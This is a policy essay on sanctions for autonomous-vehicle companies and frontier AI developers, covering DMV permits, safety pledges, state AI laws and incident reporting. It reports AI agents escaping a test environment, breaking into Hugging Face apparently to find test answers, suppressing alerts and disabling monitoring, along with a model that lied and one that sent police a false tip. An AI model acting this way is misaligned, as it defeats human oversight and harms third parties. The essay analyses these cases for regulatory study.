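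Electrek (2026) reported that an administrative law judge found the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days.

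Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Particle News reported that Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot package in the United States and Canada and began offering Full Self-Driving only as a $99-a-month subscription. On February 13, Tesla sued to overturn the finding. It called the order "deeply flawed", according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026).

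A company that sincerely disagrees with an order should obey it while asking a court to reverse it. Tesla had also kept the name through two years of formal proceedings, then dropped it within about two months once a suspension date was set. The threat therefore seems to have worked, although the subscription may have made the change commercially attractive anyway. Renaming a feature was also easy compared with making cars reliably recognise a closed road, as Waymo had to do.

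### Why a permit can act quickly

The DMV's speed varied enormously:

| Case | From the conduct to the sanction | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways | 6 days | Left freeways in every market |
| Cruise | 22 days | Stopped driverless service nationwide |
| Tesla | More than 4½ years from the first advertisements | Dropped "Autopilot" within about 60 days |

The DMV can suspend a driverless permit immediately if there is an unreasonable risk to the public. But it had to file accusations against Tesla and go through a hearing before it could punish the company for misleading advertising. Permits therefore let a regulator act quickly only if the law allows it to suspend them before a full hearing.

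When the DMV suspends a permit, delay hurts the company. Meta could keep earning from young users' data while it fought the FTC, but Cruise couldn't earn fares while its permits were suspended. The company also has to show that it has fixed the problem, instead of the regulator having to prove that it hasn't. The DMV can choose a narrower measure than a full suspension. It modified Waymo's permit but let the cars keep driving on ordinary streets.

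A permanent regulator also knows whom to contact and what normal operation looks like. Mandatory crash reports, which NHTSA has required for automated driving systems since 2021, help it notice problems. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Cruise's punishment may have encouraged Waymo to report promptly, although Waymo may always have reported serious crashes quickly.

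A crash-reporting rule doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, and the Austin cases came from bus cameras. The agency later filled some of the gap with a request for information, backed by penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. Reporting rules for AI, whether for cars or large AI models, should therefore cover dangerous near misses as well as injuries.

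### The cost of keeping safer cars off the road

A permit system can cause harm if it keeps driverless cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This is the company's own comparison, but even if the advantage were much smaller, a long suspension would lead to more injuries.

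Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have one. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025). If a six-week suspension moved all that travel into human-driven cars, it would cause 36 extra injury crashes:

(4 − 1) × 2 × 6 = 36

The true number would be lower if some passengers took a train or stayed at home. It could be higher in the long run if the suspension delayed the company's expansion or discouraged others from investing. These victims would be hard to identify, while everyone can see a person hit by a driverless car, so regulators have a political reason to be too strict.

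This is a good argument for narrow restrictions, since Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets, where most pedestrians are, while it worked on construction zones. It works poorly against suspending Cruise, because the calculation depends on knowing how often the cars crash and what they do afterwards. Once the DMV believed that Cruise had withheld part of a collision, it had little reason to trust the company's other safety data.

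## Frontier developers: safety pledges, disclosure laws and small fines

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They don't need a permit in the United States, so no American regulator can stop one as quickly as California stopped Cruise. These companies began with voluntary safety promises. Three states have since turned some of those promises into legal duties, but the fines are very small for companies of this size. Four leading developers have also weakened the promise that could have cost them most, which was to pause if a model became too dangerous.

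### Promises with no penalty

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies signed later. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The White House created no penalty for breaking a promise and no way to monitor compliance.

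Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, giving a point only if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

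These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company with good security may have good reason to say little about it, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. The wording was so vague that the two researchers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway, since it advertises the models.

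At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise to publish a safety framework, a developer's own rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the AI evaluation group METR, found that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

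Those conditions are the most expensive part of a framework to honour. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+ (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). No company got more than a B− for its safety framework, and two failed (Future of Life Institute).

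The institute campaigns for stronger action against AI risks, and several of its experts are prominent critics of the industry, so another panel might have graded more generously. The finding about the pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

Companies have also broken pledges without changing them first. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken safety promises, but this example doesn't depend much on trusting the group, because xAI had set a numerical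 limit and outsiders could see that the model exceeded it.

### Anthropic's reasons

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

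Kaplan's reason is plausible, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment. By early 2026, however, a pause would have cost the company far more than in 2023, because it was reportedly approaching $20 billion in yearly revenue. Two policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Karnofsky's reason may matter more for regulators. If a test result can stop a company's main product, the people who run the test have a reason not to find that result. A government that imposed the same rule would face the same problem unless someone outside the company ran the tests.

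### Two companies deciding whether to launch

A simple game shows how competition can lead a company to launch a product it would rather delay. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs six more months of safety work. Each would prefer that both wait, because a disaster would hurt the whole industry. But neither wants to wait while the other takes its customers. With invented figures, the choice is worth this much to each company:

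| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $8 billion | $0 |
| Launch | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Launch and pay a $4 billion sanction | $2 billion | −$1 billion |

Without a sanction, a company that expects its rival to delay will also delay, because it gets $8 billion by delaying and $6 billion by launching. If it expects the rival to launch, it will launch too, because it gets $3 billion by launching and nothing by delaying. Two fairly responsible companies can therefore both launch and end up with $3 billion each, when they could have had $8 billion each by delaying.

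The outcome depends on how far they trust each other. If q is the chance that the rival launches, delay is the better choice when:

8(1 − q) > 6(1 − q) + 3q

This holds only if q is below 40%. Extra competitors make the condition harder to meet. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 15% chance of launching, there is about a 48% chance that at least one of them does. That is above 40%, so the company won't wait if a single launch is enough to take the market.

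If both companies face a $4 billion sanction for launching, each does better to delay whatever its rival does, so both delay without having to trust each other.

A sanction on only one company is much less reliable. That company will delay, and its rival will too if it is sure of this and prefers that both wait. But if launching alone is worth $10 billion instead of $6 billion, because the first company to launch keeps most of the customers, the rival will launch as soon as it knows that the other can't. The public then gets an unsafe model anyway, and the company that waited gets nothing. A sanction on both still works in this case, because launching alone would bring in only $6 billion after the penalty.

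Anthropic's old commitment was in effect a sanction it imposed only on itself. Some developers now make their pledges depend on what competitors do, which the index's reviewers call moving the goalposts. Still, a conditional pledge that a company will keep is better than an unconditional one that it won't. The weakness is that each company decides for itself whether its rivals' actions release it from the pledge.

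The game also leaves out everyone except the two companies. If most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside them, the companies may not prefer joint delay, and more trust between them won't help.

### What the new laws require

A law that covers every large developer could work like the sanction on both companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the National Law Review, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

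New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable models |
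| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

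The American fines are very small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even for the smallest of them, the maximum first fine is only 0.2% of revenue:

$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

The repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's study paid more than twice that share. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of sales. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

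In the game above, without a fine, each company would launch if it saw more than a 40% chance that its rival would. A $1 million fine for launching would raise that threshold only to 40.02%, while a $600 million fine would raise it to 52%.

Even this overstates what the state laws do, because they don't fine a company for launching too early. A developer that publishes a weak framework, follows it and reports honestly can release a dangerous model without breaking SB 53. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is much closer to suspending a permit. It has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use its powers.

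Even small fines may be useful. A first fine under SB 53 would show developers that California is willing to enforce the law, as small fines seem to have done for the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied. But each AI developer writes its own framework, so a company may learn little from a competitor's fine.

### Smaller promises

A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk levels but doesn't tie any binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed policy voluntary, and then removed that policy's commitment to pause.

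Most lawyers would probably have advised the same thing, so it isn't strong evidence of bad faith. But it suggests that the independent audits in Illinois could achieve little by themselves, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed an undemanding framework will usually find that it did.

The EU's code of practice requires somewhat more than SB 53. METR notes that companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

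Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that California was right to leave the details open because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good standards. Gallagher accepts this but points out that someone other than the companies could write them. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar system for AI would take years to build and would need experts who don't depend on the companies for work. In the meantime, legislators could require companies to set their own numerical thresholds for a few of the worst dangers. xAI's broken rule shows that a breach can be visible even when the company chose the limit itself.

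### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The law was about a month old when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

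OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI does not seem to have been fined under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

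OpenAI may sincerely have read its framework that way, but it wrote the rule and could have clarified the wording before a product depended on it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the same principle would suit safety frameworks. Otherwise a developer could write a vague rule, get credit for it, and decide what it meant when it wanted to launch a product. But companies might then promise even less, which is another reason for the law to set some minimum requirements.

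### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI lost control of experimental models while testing their hacking abilities in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

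OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and acknowledged in an August 26 report that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research systems. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Outside researchers then found further problems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when the researchers began their tests. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

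A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)), and sued on November 16.

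The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has obstructed the investigation. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

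OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

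The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53's reporting duty may not have covered the attack, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count in some circumstances.

The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000:

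80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

As in the Grok lawsuits, a different way of counting could make the total much larger. But the court orders California wants could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and would probably matter more to the company than the money.

OpenAI announced its first changes before California's investigation, so the lawsuit can't have caused them. OpenAI also had its own strong reason to act, because the agents had broken into its systems too. The lawsuit may still affect whether OpenAI keeps the new safeguards once they slow its research.

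The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because California has threatened to sanction only OpenAI, and competitors can keep testing as before while OpenAI takes more care. But only OpenAI's agents carried out this attack, and a regulator has to start with some company. Competitors may also expect to be next.

In a separate lawsuit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If they win, a court order could bind all five competitors. But they may struggle to get one, because private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property.

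### Whether a company should pay for admitting an incident

Both lawsuits rely partly on what companies disclosed about themselves. California cites OpenAI's report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The nonprofits cite a false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, an incident Anthropic described in its own report in October. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less.

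Let R be the cost of reporting an incident, H the cost if someone else exposes an incident that the company hid, and p the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about money reports when:

R < p × H

Under SB 53, the maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, that fine adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence. A public report that leads to a subpoena and a lawsuit can easily cost more than that in legal fees alone. Exposure would also bring a scandal and lawsuits, so H is much higher than $1 million, but the fine contributes very little to it.

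A regulator can lower the fine for violators who report themselves without weakening deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that the regulator can charge them roughly what they would have expected to pay if they had hidden the violation. Their incentive to avoid the violation stays the same, and the regulator spends less on investigation.

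Leniency seems to work best alongside a threat. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor compared with those the agency found itself. A developer might similarly report its harmless incidents and keep quiet about the worst.

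In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most mistakes they reported promptly, and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 (Nørbjerg 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*). Several things changed together, so it's hard to say how much of the rise came from immunity. Controllers also have less to gain from hiding a mistake than a company has from hiding a fault in its main product. Still, such a large increase suggests that fear of punishment had kept many incidents hidden.

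*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes another incentive for developers to report incidents and near misses to the government. Only those that participated would receive safety information from their competitors. The government would not have to give up any penalties, but the companies with the most to hide might choose not to participate.

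Raising the chance of exposure would help with those companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and collecting reports of harm. Hiding an incident is much riskier for a company when its employees can safely contact a regulator.

OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim already knew, so punishing OpenAI for it should do little to discourage disclosure. The other losses of control are a harder case, since outsiders may never have learned about many of them. If the court penalises OpenAI for concealing incidents or misleading people about them, other developers will have more reason to be open. But treating each incident that OpenAI admitted as a separate violation would give them a reason to stop keeping track of their own.
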